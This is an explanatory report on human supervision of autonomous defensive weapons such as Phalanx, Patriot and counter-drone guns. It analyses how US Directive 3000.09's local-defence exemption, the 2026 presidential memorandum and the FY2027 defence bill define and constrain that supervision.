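# Human supervision as a safeguard for autonomous weapons limited to local defence

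## What is a supervised defensive weapon, and why is the firing automated?

An autonomous weapon system can select and engage targets without further action by an operator once a person has activated it. The longest-established kind is defensive. These guns and missile launchers shoot down incoming missiles, rockets, aircraft and drones while a crew member watches and can stop the weapon. US policy calls this an operator-supervised autonomous weapon system, or a supervised weapon for short. The crew member watching is the supervisor, and the supervisor's veto is the act of stopping an engagement that the weapon has chosen or begun.

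These weapons are old and common. Engineers at Bell Laboratories and MIT built the first automatic air defence system, the Mark 56, during the Second World War, according to *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2017), a survey by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI). The survey found that at least 89 countries had automatic air defences. Research for the *Ethical Autonomy Working Paper* (2015) found at least 30, but it counted only countries whose defences have a mode in which the weapon fires by itself under human supervision.

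### One engagement, step by step

One example is Phalanx, a radar-guided 20-millimetre gun that the US Navy has carried since 1980 as a ship's last defence against missiles. At the distances given by NavWeaps, a reference site on naval weapons, an engagement with a missile flying just under the speed of sound lasts about a minute.

People make many of the decisions before anything appears on the radar. Someone loads the gun, switches it on and chooses its mode. An operator can also adjust the lowest and highest speeds at which an approaching object counts as a threat. SIPRI adds that, for air defences in general, crews usually enter the flight paths of civilian and friendly aircraft, which the system uses to calculate zones where it is safe to shoot.

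**Detect and track.** The search radar, turning 90 times a minute, picks up an object at about 10 nautical miles (18.5 km). The software opens a track, a running estimate of the object's position, motion and identity. The operator, at a control panel deep in the ship, has a new contact to assess but little information about it yet.

**Classify.** Phalanx treats an object as a threat if it is getting closer, could manoeuvre to hit the ship given its heading and speed, and is travelling at a speed between the two limits. This test does not establish what the object is. Phalanx does not even read the coded radio reply by which friendly aircraft identify themselves (the "identification, friend or foe" signal). Larger systems often do, but SIPRI points out that a reply can only confirm that an aircraft is friendly. The lack of a valid reply does not show that it is hostile, because it could be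 an airliner or a friendly jet with a broken transponder.

A person can add most at this step, because they may have a flight schedule, a radio call or a warning from another ship. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) describes the human contribution to the first stage of an engagement as outside information and context. Hawley is an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory who spent more than 35 years around Patriot, the Army's main air defence missile system.

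When several threats arrive together, the software ranks them to select a target. Close-in guns generally take the most imminent threat first. Israel's Iron Dome, which fires missiles at rockets, predicts where each rocket will land and whether it is worth intercepting. Phalanx can process up to six threats at a time. It assigns priorities and locks a second radar onto the target at about 5 miles. A supervisor who thinks the computer has picked the wrong object needs to act at about this point.

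If the gun is in automatic mode, it opens fire when the target is about 2 miles away. The second radar tracks both the target and the outgoing rounds, and the computer keeps adjusting the gun's aim until the rounds meet the target. An operator can cut a burst short but cannot recall rounds already fired. Missiles give operators slightly more control, since a Patriot operator can abort an interceptor in flight.

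In the assessment step, Phalanx classifies a target as destroyed when it vanishes from the radar, or when its speed and direction change abruptly as the airframe breaks up. The gun then moves to the next threat or stops firing, and the system keeps searching. Here too, the assessment is automatic, and a person can only check it afterwards.

The operator cannot necessarily intervene at each of these steps. Patriot's automatic mode is close to all or nothing, and Hawley complains that it has few "decision leverage points", places where an operator can influence what the computer does next.

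### Approving, supervising, or letting go

Human roles differ mostly in what happens if the person does nothing. A weapon that needs a person to approve each target will not fire, while one that a person supervises with a veto will. Patriot can operate either way, and the operator, console and track may be the same in both modes. Hawley explains that in semi-automatic mode an operator must authorise the engagement, while in automatic mode the system shoots unless an operator halts it.

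A person can also activate a weapon and leave it to operate unsupervised. Horowitz (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, describes a future air-to-air missile that would look for its own target after launch, with no way for anyone to overrule it. Human judgement would be limited to the decision to launch.

The popular labels for the three roles are "in the loop", "on the loop" and "out of the loop". The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025) matches them to the categories of US policy: semi-autonomous weapons, operator-supervised weapons, and weapons that run with no further human intervention. The match is only rough, because a semi-autonomous weapon may engage a specific group of targets that an operator has selected, such as one formation of tanks, so "in the loop" need not mean that the operator approves each shot. Horowitz, who worked in the Pentagon office that rewrote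 the policy in 2023, would stop using the word "loop" because it suggests continuous human oversight, which many ordinary guided weapons have never had. It also obscures the difference between the commander who authorises force and the operator at the console.

Another problem with the labels is that people apply them to weapons, when they describe settings. Whether a weapon is supervised depends on how its owner has currently set it. Phalanx has a manual mode, a semi-automatic mode that needs approval to fire and a fully automatic mode, according to *Sailors Talk To Phalanx CIWS As It Targets A 737*, an article on the defence news site TWZ. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* makes the same point about Anduril's Altius, an attack drone. The Altius can reportedly carry out a whole mission by itself, but its operators run it so that a person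 makes the final decision.

### The main families

Phalanx is the best-known close-in gun for ships, and the Dutch Goalkeeper does the same job. The US Navy's *MK 15* (2021) fact sheet lists a rate of 4,500 rounds a minute against missiles and aircraft and a magazine of 1,550 rounds, enough for about 20 seconds of continuous fire. Sources differ on how navies normally run these guns. SIPRI assumes that they fire by themselves under supervision as standard, because they are the last line of defence, but it also says that information is too scarce for detailed comparison. Horowitz writes that a person normally controls Phalanx directly, and switches it to automatic when more threats arrive than a person can track and engage. TWZ likewise ties the automatic mode to very specific combat situations. Horowitz's account is probably the better guide for the US Navy, since SIPRI presents its view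 as an assumption. Other navies may do things differently.

**Longer-range air defence missiles.** The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Army's Patriot Air and Missile Defense System* (2026) reports that a Patriot radar can track more than 100 potential targets at ranges of over 100 km. Typically three people run the engagement from a control station, the only crewed part of the unit. The report adds that the Army no longer uses the automatic mode because of past friendly-fire incidents. The system still has that mode, but as the Army runs it, Patriot classifies the track and makes a recommendation, and a person must approve the engagement. Aegis, the combat system of US cruisers and destroyers, went to sea in 1983. In *The shield of the fleet*, Watermolen (2025) describes for the Navy how Aegis goes from detection to engagement in seconds, though operators still select the weapon. SIPRI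 reports that crews reserve its fully automatic mode for self-defence against anti-ship cruise missiles.

**Counter-rocket guns.** The US Army mounted Phalanx on a trailer, called it C-RAM or Centurion, and sent the first ones to Iraq in 2005 to protect bases from rockets and mortar shells. The land version fires rounds that destroy themselves in the air so that they don't fall on the base. It engages only incoming projectiles, while the ship version can also fire at fast boats. SIPRI attributes this difference to the higher risk on land of hitting the wrong thing. A human operator certifies the target, according to the U.S. Army's *C-RAM transforms defense tactics*, so the gun normally waits for approval before firing. Its effectiveness is uncertain. TWZ's *Centurion's Roaring Whips Of Exploding Shells Are Still Engaging Rockets* reports hearsay success rates of between 60% and 80%, and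 estimates that one gun holds enough ammunition for five to nine engagements.

Vehicle active protection systems sit on tanks and other armoured vehicles and knock down anti-tank missiles and rockets just before they strike, usually with a small rocket or a blast of shot. Israel and Russia have both used them in combat, according to SIPRI. Israeli forces reported far fewer armoured vehicles lost in Gaza in 2014, when their tanks carried the Israeli-made Trophy system, than in Lebanon in 2006. SIPRI examined 17 models and found that every one runs the whole sequence alone, because there is far too little time for a person to authorise the shot or even supervise it. One German system reacts in under a millisecond. The crew can override the system or shut it down, but only in time to affect later shots. For the shot in progress, the crew's role is much closer to that of someone who activated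 the weapon and left.

**Counter-drone guns** are the newest family, and there is strong pressure to field more of them. Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*, reported in November on a Pentagon memo meant to reform the slow approval process for buying and fielding weapons that take out drones. The current Phalanx, already at sea, has a stabilised optical sensor that lets it engage drones, helicopters and small fast boats, at a reduced 3,000 rounds a minute. Drones are harder to classify than cruise missiles. A small drone may fly no faster than a bird, so its speed and heading reveal much less about what it is, and classification depends more on the sensor's image. If a gun has both modes, as Phalanx does, the mode its owner chooses determines whether it waits for approval before firing.

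### Speed and numbers

Except for vehicle protection systems, most of these weapons seem to spend most of their time in a mode where a person must approve firing. Automatic fire is reserved for emergencies, when threats are too fast or too numerous for a person to approve each shot.

In October 1967, Egyptian missile boats sank the Israeli destroyer Eilat with Soviet-made Styx missiles, which showed navies the danger of fast missiles. Until then, according to NavWeaps, fleet air defence had focused on piloted aircraft. Warships had no defence against a small, fast missile flying low, and Phalanx was one of the American responses. The Navy still emphasises speed when describing close-in weapons, and *Close-in Weapons Systems* (Kunstmann, 2025) refers to automated responses that exceed human reaction times. An attack is time-critical when it arrives too fast for a person to authorise each shot,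 however many operators are on duty.

A saturation attack poses a separate difficulty because it involves more simultaneous threats than people can handle one by one, even if they could have managed each alone. Rear Admiral Tom Druggan, speaking in the *Maritime Security Dialogue*, a series run by the Washington think tank CSIS, said Aegis grew out of concern about such attacks, because the Navy knew its older weapons could not stop a large number of cruise missiles reaching a group of ships almost simultaneously.

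Hawley, who is otherwise very critical of how the Army used Patriot, accepts that operators who insist on approving every shot, or who supervise too tightly, could be overwhelmed by a mass of ballistic missiles. He thinks a high level of automation is clearly necessary in such cases, but he objects to using the same automation in settings that do not suit it. Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, a 1970s system for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space, where there was little else to hit. Patriot operates at lower altitudes, where there is a lot of other air traffic.

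Leaving the automation off can also be dangerous. When Iraqi aircraft fired two Exocet missiles at the frigate USS Stark in 1987, the ship's Phalanx gun was on standby and never engaged them. Thirty-seven sailors died. In automatic mode, the gun might have stopped the missiles, though it could also have missed.

### Why defence looks like the easy case

Even organisations that campaign against autonomous weapons tend to criticise supervised defensive weapons less. *Increasing Complexity* (2023), by the Dutch peace organisation PAX, says that Phalanx and Goalkeeper have raised far fewer legal and ethical concerns than other autonomous weapons. Stop Killer Robots' *Increasing Autonomy in Weapons Systems* describes the older systems as mostly defensive, often fixed in place, close to their operators and limited in the types of target they engage.

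The reasoning behind it probably rests on the target, the location and the crew. The target is an object on a collision course at missile speed, with a signature that radar can measure. Nobody has to judge whether it is a combatant or is trying to surrender, the kind of judgement Horowitz finds hardest to imagine handing to a machine. Guns that automatically engage people exist, but SIPRI could find only three models of these robotic sentries. A ship or base also defends a small, known volume of space, and its crew can learn what normally flies there. As a rule of thumb, Horowitz suggests that the "cleaner" the battlefield, the easier it is to see an autonomous weapon working well, and open sea with a missile over it is among the cleanest. Finally, the crew is present, can reach the controls and has a strong interest in the gun working.

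US policy reflects this confidence. It exempts supervised weapons that defend ships and bases from the extra approval by senior officials that most autonomous weapons need. According to Horowitz, the reason is that the ordinary reviews already make these weapons safe enough.

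## What does US policy require of human supervision?

The main US rules on autonomous weapons are in Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, which took effect on 25 January 2023 and replaced a version from November 2012. The directive covers the design, purchase, testing and field use of these weapons. It does not cover mines, cyber weapons or unarmed vehicles.

The directive does not require a person to supervise every autonomous weapon. Horowitz, then at the Pentagon, told reporters in January 2023 that it "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system", according to Breaking Defense. A military service may propose a weapon that nobody can stop after launch, and senior officials will decide whether to approve it. An operator-supervised weapon that engages only materiel targets in local defence can skip this review, so the exemption depends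 partly on what the directive means by "operator-supervised".

### The definition

The glossary describes an operator-supervised autonomous weapon system as one "designed to provide operators with the ability to intervene and terminate engagements". Operators must be able to do this "before unacceptable levels of damage occur", even if the weapon system fails.

The definition requires designers to build in a way to stop the weapon in time, such as a cut-off switch or a console command. It does not cover what the operator is doing, so a gun still counts as an operator-supervised weapon when its operator is tired, distracted or watching four other guns.

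The definition also sets no level of attention, no limit on how many weapons one person may supervise, no response time and no minimum rate at which supervisors must stop wrongful engagements. A ship's gun meets the definition whether its operator is rested and watching a single console with the day's civilian flight schedule to hand, or six hours into a watch and covering several consoles without a schedule.

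A department-wide policy perhaps should not set such numbers, since a limit that suits a ship's gun could make no sense for a Patriot battery. The Department of Defense leaves the detail to the military services, which must write doctrine and procedures for each weapon. It also makes the under secretary for research and engineering responsible for overseeing minimum thresholds of risk and reliability. A Navy manual may well limit a supervisor's workload, but a weapon whose manual had no such limit would still count as supervised.

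The most demanding part of the definition is that the operator must be able to intervene before the weapon does unacceptable damage, however little time that allows. If Phalanx mistakes an airliner for a missile, the first burst may do unacceptable damage, so the operator must be able to act before the gun fires. On a strict reading, a weapon that leaves no time for this is not operator-supervised. The protection systems on tanks are a hard case because the crew can only affect later shots. These systems would qualify only if the damage from one mistaken shot counted as acceptable.

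The glossary does not define "unacceptable". Its closest entry is "unintended engagement", which includes collateral damage beyond what is consistent with the law of war, the rules of engagement and the commander's intent. If the same standard applies to supervised weapons, the limit changes with the commander's orders. Engineers would then have to design for a limit that is not set until years later, when a particular commander uses the weapon in a particular place.

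### Failures and unintended engagements

One of the directive's stated purposes is to minimise the probability and consequences of failures that could lead to unintended engagements. It defines failure very broadly, as any actual or perceived loss of intended function. The causes it lists include human error, faulty interaction between people and machines, degraded communications, jamming, decoys, cyberattacks and unanticipated situations on the battlefield, as well as malfunctions and coding errors.

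Under this broad definition, an operator's own mistake counts as a failure, and operators must be able to stop a supervised weapon even when a failure occurs. Read literally, this requirement means the design would have to allow for a supervisor who misreads the display, perhaps by giving a second person a veto or by making the weapon wait when a track looks doubtful. A looser reading is that the off switch must keep working when other parts break. The directive does not settle which reading is right, though the looser one is much easier to test.

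Degraded communications raise a similar problem when the supervisor is not next to the weapon. If jamming cuts the link, the supervisor can no longer veto an attack. Designers could let the weapon keep firing unsupervised, or make it stop whenever it loses the link, which would let an enemy disable the defence by jamming.

An unintended engagement is the use of force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not intend to target. A weapon can cause one even when it works exactly as designed. For example, a gun might fire on a friendly helicopter because the helicopter meets the gun's programmed criteria for a threat.

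An engagement that the supervisor saw and allowed is harder to classify. Suppose an operator sees a track labelled as a missile, believes the label and lets the weapon fire, but the object turns out to be a friendly jet. The operator meant to shoot at that track, but nobody meant to target a friendly jet. The natural reading is that this engagement was also unintended, even though the operator allowed it.

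The glossary also qualifies the word "minimise". Minimising failure means reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", not achieving "the lowest possible level of risk by never engaging targets". The second phrase rejects only one way of lowering risk, which is never to shoot. That is reasonable for a defensive gun, which has to fire to stop a missile even though firing creates a risk of hitting an airliner.

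The first phrase matters more because it makes safety a trade-off against the mission, and the directive does not set an acceptable level of risk. When a weapon goes through senior review, the officials who approve it in effect decide how much risk is acceptable. For an exempt weapon, whoever approves it in the ordinary purchasing process makes that decision.

### What still binds an exempt weapon

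The exemption covers only the senior review. The directive's general duties, which are fairly extensive, apply to every autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon.

The services must test hardware and software in realistic conditions, including against an enemy who adapts, and must look for behaviour that the designers did not anticipate. If the system changes after the initial operational tests, it must be tested again to check that critical safety features still work. The service that owns the weapon must also watch for changes in its surroundings that make retesting necessary, which could matter a great deal for an old gun that must now counter small drones.

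**Limits of time and area.** A weapon must complete its engagements within a time and area consistent with the commander's and operator's intentions. If it cannot, it must end the engagement or get further input from the operator before continuing. This safeguard is unusual because the weapon must do this even if no supervisor has noticed a problem.

US policy requires controls that trained operators can readily understand. The interface must make clear which actions the operator performs and which the system performs, give transparent feedback on the system's status, and provide clear procedures for activating and deactivating the system's functions.

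These requirements help a supervisor understand the state of the weapon, but not necessarily the identity of its target. A display could correctly show that the gun is loaded, in automatic mode and tracking a contact, yet give the operator no way to tell that the contact is an airliner. Another clause calls for technologies and data sources that relevant personnel can audit and explain, which is probably more useful to investigators after an incident than to someone with less than a minute to act.

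The services must certify that operators are trained to exercise appropriate human judgement, and must periodically review that training so that operators and commanders understand what the weapon's autonomy can and cannot do. Anyone who authorises, directs or operates the weapon must use "appropriate care" and follow the law of war, applicable treaties, safety rules and rules of engagement. This duty of care is the closest the Department of Defense comes to requiring a supervisor to pay attention. It would be hard to argue that an operator who ignored the screen was using appropriate care, but the duty does not specify how closely a person must watch or how long anyone can reasonably keep watching.

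Lawyers must review the planned purchase or modification of a weapon for consistency with domestic and international law, particularly the law of war.

Under paragraph 2.2.b, the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment must ensure that the department's purchasing rules require a written record of any decision that a weapon is exempt. Officials should make this record before formal development and again before fielding. The paragraph does not specify who makes the decision or what evidence they need, and it does not require anyone to publish the record. A service that is unsure whether a weapon is exempt can ask the Autonomous Weapon Systems Working Group, a panel of officials from across the department, but does not have to.

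The exemption also depends on how people use the weapon. Commanders of US operations around the world must ensure that nobody uses or modifies an exempt weapon for any non-exempt purpose without senior approval. A commander would need that approval, for example, to set a gun exempted for base defence to attack vehicles on a distant road.

### What the exemption removes

An autonomous weapon without an exemption needs approval twice. The under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must all approve it before formal development, which begins roughly when the department moves from maturing a technology to engineering a product. The same officials must approve it again before fielding, except that the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replaces the one for research and engineering.

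The reviewers have seven points to verify each time. Most of them repeat duties that bind exempt weapons too, as the table shows.

| Subject | Duty for every weapon, including exempt ones | What senior reviewers add |
|---|---|---|
| Human judgement | The service designs the weapon to allow appropriate levels of it | They verify the design, and later verify that the service has demonstrated this with the real interface, doctrine and training |
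| Time and area | The weapon keeps within intended limits, stops or gets operator input | They verify before development that the design does this |
| Risk to non-targets | The service designs and tests the weapon to minimise failures that cause unintended engagements | They verify before development that the design and planned use account for risks to non-targets |
| Correcting faults | For weapons that use AI, tests confirm that the service can reprogram the algorithms rapidly | They verify that the service has shown it can reprogram the system fast enough to correct unintended behaviour |
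| Training | The service certifies operators and periodically reviews the training | They verify that operators and commanders have adequate training and doctrine and use them |
| Law | The service ensures that a legal review takes place | They verify a preliminary and then a full review, both in coordination with the department's General Counsel |

The exemption mostly removes outside checking and leaves most of the rules in place. The clearest substantive loss is the check on risks to people and things that are not targets. Reviewers must verify that the weapon's logic for selecting and engaging targets, combined with the plan for using it, accounts for these risks. For an air defence gun, they would include risks to airliners near the base. The general duty to minimise unintended engagements should cover many of the same risks, but no senior official has to confirm that it does.

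The service that wants the weapon carries out most of the remaining checks. The main exception is the office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation, which evaluates whether weapons it oversees have met testing standards. This year's Pentagon budget request would cut the office's funding by two-thirds, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026).

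Horowitz defends the exemption by arguing that ordinary reviews already make these weapons safe enough. That argument depends on the reviews being thorough, so the proposed cut weakens it. The November memo on slow counter-drone approvals, which Vincent reported, may weaken it too, although faster approvals are not necessarily less thorough. Testing matters more for newer counter-drone guns, which lack the decades of service that guns like Phalanx have.

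The senior review is also not a guarantee, since the deputy secretary of defense can waive it in cases of urgent military need. Outsiders have little idea how strict it is. A Pentagon spokesperson quoted in DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) would not comment on the review of any particular weapon. Almost three years later, DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) described the department as still largely unforthcoming. Without examples of weapons that the reviewers rejected or changed, outsiders cannot tell how much the exemption reduces safety in practice.

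### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

The directive's central standard is that commanders and operators must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The phrase appears throughout the document, but the glossary does not define it.

In a 2016 statement cited by Just Security, the US Mission to the United Nations described the US standard for human judgement as deliberately vague, because the right level of judgement changes with the environment in which the weapon operates. Just Security describes deciding what is appropriate as a calculation of risk, based on factors such as what the weapon does, how much time there is to engage, where the weapon operates and how it might fail. The standard does not require an operator to be in constant control.

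Defensive weapons provide a good argument for this flexibility, because a single fixed rule would be too strict for some of them or too lax for others. A ship may have only seconds to stop a missile, so people can best use their judgement beforehand, and the ship could be lost if someone had to approve every shot. In airspace full of friendly aircraft, good judgement may require a person to approve every shot, and the Army now runs Patriot that way.

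Critics object that the standard is too vague to constrain anyone, and the Arms Control Association notes that it has lacked a clear definition. For example, the directive contains no test for whether a service's proposal to have one person supervise twelve guns would be appropriate. This vagueness matters most for exempt weapons, which the Pentagon examines least, because the service can make that judgement alone. Weapons under senior review are judged by three high officials with different responsibilities.

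The standard also applies to weapons that nobody supervises. An air-to-air missile that finds its own target after launch can meet the standard if the reviewers think that the decision to launch involved enough human judgement. So the requirement for "appropriate levels of human judgment" does not by itself mean that a person must watch the weapon.

Changing the phrase would not obviously help. The best-known alternative in international debate, "meaningful human control", is equally ambiguous according to Just Security. It might be more practical to keep the flexible standard and require each service to record how it applied the standard: how many weapons one person supervises, how long that person has to act, what information they have, and why the service thinks this is enough. The directive requires doctrine and procedures for every weapon, but not a reasoned explanation of this kind.

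Opinions about the 2023 rewrite split along similar lines. Kahn (2023), in *Decoding the Defense Department’s Updated Directive on Autonomous Weapons*, welcomed it for its clarity and transparent governance and thought it changed little of substance. Klare (2023), writing for the Arms Control Association, thought it seemed designed to help bring autonomous weapons into the arsenal. Both describe a clearer review process, but they differ on whether making the route to approval easier to follow is a good thing.

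### The 2026 order to rewrite the directive

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which is about speeding up the use of AI in national security. It gave the Secretary of War 90 days, until about 3 September, to update Directive 3000.09. The department must then review the directive every year. (The Department of Defense has used "Department of War" as a secondary name since September 2025, as the Congressional Research Service explains.)

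The order shortens the directive's revision interval from ten years to one. Horowitz told reporters in 2023 that the department has to reissue, update or cancel its directives every ten years, and that this timetable had driven that year's version, Breaking Defense reported. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* therefore slightly overstates the change when it calls the new interval the directive's first fixed revision cycle.

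The memorandum followed months of pressure to loosen restrictions on military AI. The Pentagon had adopted a policy requiring suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their AI models, according to the Arms Control Association. In February and March it took coercive action against the AI company Anthropic, which had refused contract changes that would remove safeguards against the use of its models for fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance.

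Two of the memorandum's aims relate to supervision, and they may conflict. Agencies must eliminate "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", and a military service in a hurry could easily see the senior review as one. Agencies must also ensure that AI systems are reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. The White House defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and take corrective action as needed. This closely resembles the directive's definition of a supervised weapon, which also describes an ability, but the White House's definition does not require that people be able to act before unacceptable damage occurs. The memorandum mentions human oversight only once, in a complaint that America's competitors show little regard for it.

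In a letter that June, Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator from Arizona, doubted that the 90-day deadline allowed enough analysis of the risks to US troops. Gallego asked how the new version would prevent friendly fire by autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, and requested answers by 26 June. Gallego also warned that adversaries might manipulate hastily fielded systems to cause incidents, because an incident could lead a host country to restrict US access to its bases or airspace.

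CSIS has proposed that the policy treat the whole "kill chain", the sequence from finding a target to striking it, as a single weapon system. Just Security prefers a modest update but raises a related concern that autonomy may increasingly lie in networks of connected systems instead of individual weapons. This could undermine the definition of supervision. If software elsewhere on a network classifies a track as hostile, the person at the gun may be able to stop it firing but not see how the software reached that classification, and the gun would still meet the current definition.

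No replacement for the January 2023 directive was known as of early December 2026, three months after the deadline, though the Pentagon may have issued one with little publicity. The 2023 text is therefore the best available guide to the rules.

### The supervision clauses in the defence bill

Congress has been working on its own rules for autonomous weapons. On 10 June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft of the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal year 2027, the annual bill that sets defence policy. The draft's provisions on autonomous weapons largely follow a bill by two Democratic senators, Chris Coons and Jack Reed, and the committee's Republican majority accepted them. The committee also largely endorsed the Pentagon's embrace of lethal autonomous weapons and urged the department to "maximize uses" of them and of military AI.

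According to the Arms Control Association, the draft would keep the standard of "appropriate levels of human judgment" but spell out some of what it involves. Systems would have to:

- allow supervision by human operators
- include a way to intervene or terminate
- include fail-safes that enable manual control
- give controllers adequate monitoring data
- keep records of the data and logic behind target selection.

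This would go beyond the directive, which treats supervision as a feature that some autonomous weapons have and others lack. But these clauses, like the directive, mostly describe the machine, and a machine that allows supervision may not be supervised well.

The draft would also write the senior review into law, so the Pentagon could not remove it by rewriting its own directive. This became more important after the June memorandum.

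The most useful proposal for judging human supervision may be an incident repository of data on system failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. The public often sees nothing when a supervisor stops a wrongful engagement, whereas a failure to stop one may leave wreckage and lead to an investigation. Records of near misses could show how often people catch a weapon's mistakes and how often a weapon avoids disaster for some other reason. The directive has no equivalent, although it does require the services to collect data and monitor weapons after fielding.

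It is unclear how much of this survived negotiations with the House. On 8 December the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released a compromise text based on its own draft and the version the House passed on 22 July. The Defense Post's *Final $1.14 Trillion US Defense Bill Leaves Out Iran War Limits* (2026) covered the compromise the next day, when it was still a bill.

The compromise is the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026). None of the section headings in its parts on procurement and research mentions human supervision of weapons. The negotiators may have dropped the clauses, or the clauses may be in another part of the very long bill. One procurement heading, for Section 113, bears directly on local defence. It concerns standards for "networked, autonomous, kinetic capabilities" to protect against small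 drones, a description that would fit many of the newest counter-drone guns. It is unclear from the heading whether those standards cover human supervision.

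## Which weapons and situations count as local defence?

Under the 2023 directive, a supervised weapon must meet several conditions to skip the senior review. It must engage materiel targets, meaning equipment such as missiles, drones and vehicles, rather than people. It must do so for "local defense", roughly the close protection of a base, ship or vehicle, and to intercept a time-critical or saturation attack. People must also be present at the base or aboard the ship or vehicle being defended. A separate clause, new in 2023, exempts weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels, with fewer conditions.

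In 2019, a Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense that the directive had not required a senior review of any weapon in the more than six years since it took effect. Either no proposed weapon had fallen outside the exemptions, or officials had waived the review for those that did.

### The exemption in 2012 and 2023

The Department of Defense's 2012 version was shorter and narrower. It exempted "human-supervised" weapons that intercepted time-critical or saturation attacks in static defence of "manned installations" or onboard defence of "manned platforms" such as ships, aircraft and tanks. The weapons could not select humans as targets.

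| Subject | 2012 | 2023 | Effect on the supervisor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targets | Anything except humans selected as targets | Materiel targets only | Very little |
| Bases with people | Static defence | Static defence, including by a networked weapon somewhere else | May be far from the weapon or from the base |
| Ships, aircraft and vehicles with people aboard | Onboard defence | Onboard defence, networked defence or both | May be on a different platform from the one under attack |
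| Uncrewed vehicles and vessels | No exemption for supervised guns or missiles | Exempt when deployed on operations | Cannot be aboard, so depends on sensors and a link |

The new wording on targets is probably the least important change. A gun that shoots only at missiles and drones satisfies both versions. The 2023 wording may be slightly narrower, because a bunker is not a human but is hard to call equipment.

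The changes to location matter more. The 2012 directive did not specify where the supervisor had to be, but a weapon that defended a ship had to be on board, so its supervisor probably was too. That person could call the bridge, ask a lookout what was nearby and hear the same radio traffic as the rest of the crew.

Since 2023, a missile battery on a headland has been able to protect a port 30 km along the coast and still be exempt. A destroyer can likewise fire automatically at a missile heading for a supply ship. The military case for this is strong, because the base or ship under attack may have no interceptors of its own or be badly placed to use them. Breaking Defense points out that the change also suits the Pentagon's effort to spread its weapons out and run them over a network.

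As a result, the supervisor may know either more or less. Several radars looking from different angles can produce a better track than one, and a network can carry air traffic data that a lone gun crew would not see. But the supervisor on the headland may not know that a medical helicopter lands at the port every morning, even if someone at the port does. The directive does not require anyone to pass on that kind of knowledge.

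Breaking Defense goes further, concluding that the weapon may keep firing if the network fails and no supervisor is on site. The directive's wording doesn't clearly support this. The networked clause concerns the distance between the weapon and the installation and, as before, leaves the supervisor's location open. A supervised weapon must also let its operator intervene even during a failure, and the directive counts degraded communications as a failure. A weapon that nobody can stop therefore seems to fall outside the exemption.

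The 2023 directive has no explicit rule for a lost communications link. The 2012 version required designers to ensure that semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms would not start choosing their own targets when communications failed. The rule may have been dropped as redundant, because a weapon that did this would have an autonomous mode and would no longer qualify as semi-autonomous. But an explicit design rule is easier to check than one that must be inferred from two definitions.

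### A looser rule for robots than for crews

The clause on uncrewed vehicles and vessels exempts supervised weapons that engage materiel targets "for defending" them. It omits the word "local" and the condition that the attack be time-critical or a saturation attack. The omission was probably deliberate, because the directive's flow chart for deciding which weapons need review also includes that condition for crewed platforms but not for uncrewed ones.

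An automatic gun on a crewed tank is exempt only if its purpose is to stop attacks that are too fast or too numerous for people to handle one by one, but an automatic gun on a robot is exempt however slow the attack. This is odd, because saving a crew is the best reason for letting a machine fire without waiting for approval, and the robot has no crew. If a single enemy vehicle approaches a robot at walking pace, automatic fire is exempt even though an operator has plenty of time to approve the shot.

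The directive gives no explanation, but the drafters may have reasoned that a robot has nobody aboard to notice an attack and that a radio link adds delay, so even an ordinary attack could be hard to answer in time.

Soon after this clause was published, Zachary Kallenborn, a policy fellow at George Mason University, told Breaking Defense that too much depended on the word "defending". Almost any weapon on a drone in enemy territory could pass as a means of defending the drone. His example was a four-legged supply robot with an autonomous cannon to protect itself. If it wandered near an enemy tank formation, it could fight the tanks even if no senior official had approved the weapon, so long as it did not target humans.

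Kallenborn is right about the text, I think most readers would agree, though other rules narrow the gap somewhat.

A commander who sent robots towards tanks so that the robots could "defend" themselves would arguably be using them to attack, which needs senior approval. But the line between defence and attack depends on the commander's purpose, which is hard for anyone outside the unit to check.

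### How near is "local", and what is an attack?

The Department of Defense does not define "local" in the directive or give a distance. A Phalanx gun that opens fire at 2 miles counts as local under any interpretation. Patriot is a less obvious case, since its radar can track targets more than 100 km away. Breaking Defense, drawing on Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, treats the automatic modes of both Patriot and Aegis as exempt under the 2012 and 2023 versions, which, if correct, would mean that "local" is not limited to short-range weapons.

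It could instead refer to what the weapon protects, such as a port or a ship rather than a whole region. That fits the networked clause better, because a weapon can now defend a place from somewhere else. But the exemption would then put no limit on how much airspace one supervisor has to understand. That airspace may be a few miles of mostly empty sky around a ship at sea, but it could include several airports around a long-range battery.

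"Time-critical" and "saturation" are also undefined, so it is unclear how the exemption applies to small drones. A quadcopter flying at 15 metres a second takes more than two minutes to cover 2 km, longer than Phalanx has to engage a missile flying just under the speed of sound. That may be enough time for a person to approve a shot at one drone, but thirty arriving together would probably be a saturation attack. A gun built to stop thirty drones could therefore qualify for the exemption, while a crew that left it in automatic mode against a single drone might be using it outside the exemption.

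There must also be an attempted attack. A drone filming a base from overhead may be a serious security problem, but it is not obviously attacking anything. On a plain reading, a gun meant to shoot down such drones automatically would need senior review. A military service could reply that nobody can tell whether a drone is carrying a camera or a bomb until it is too late.

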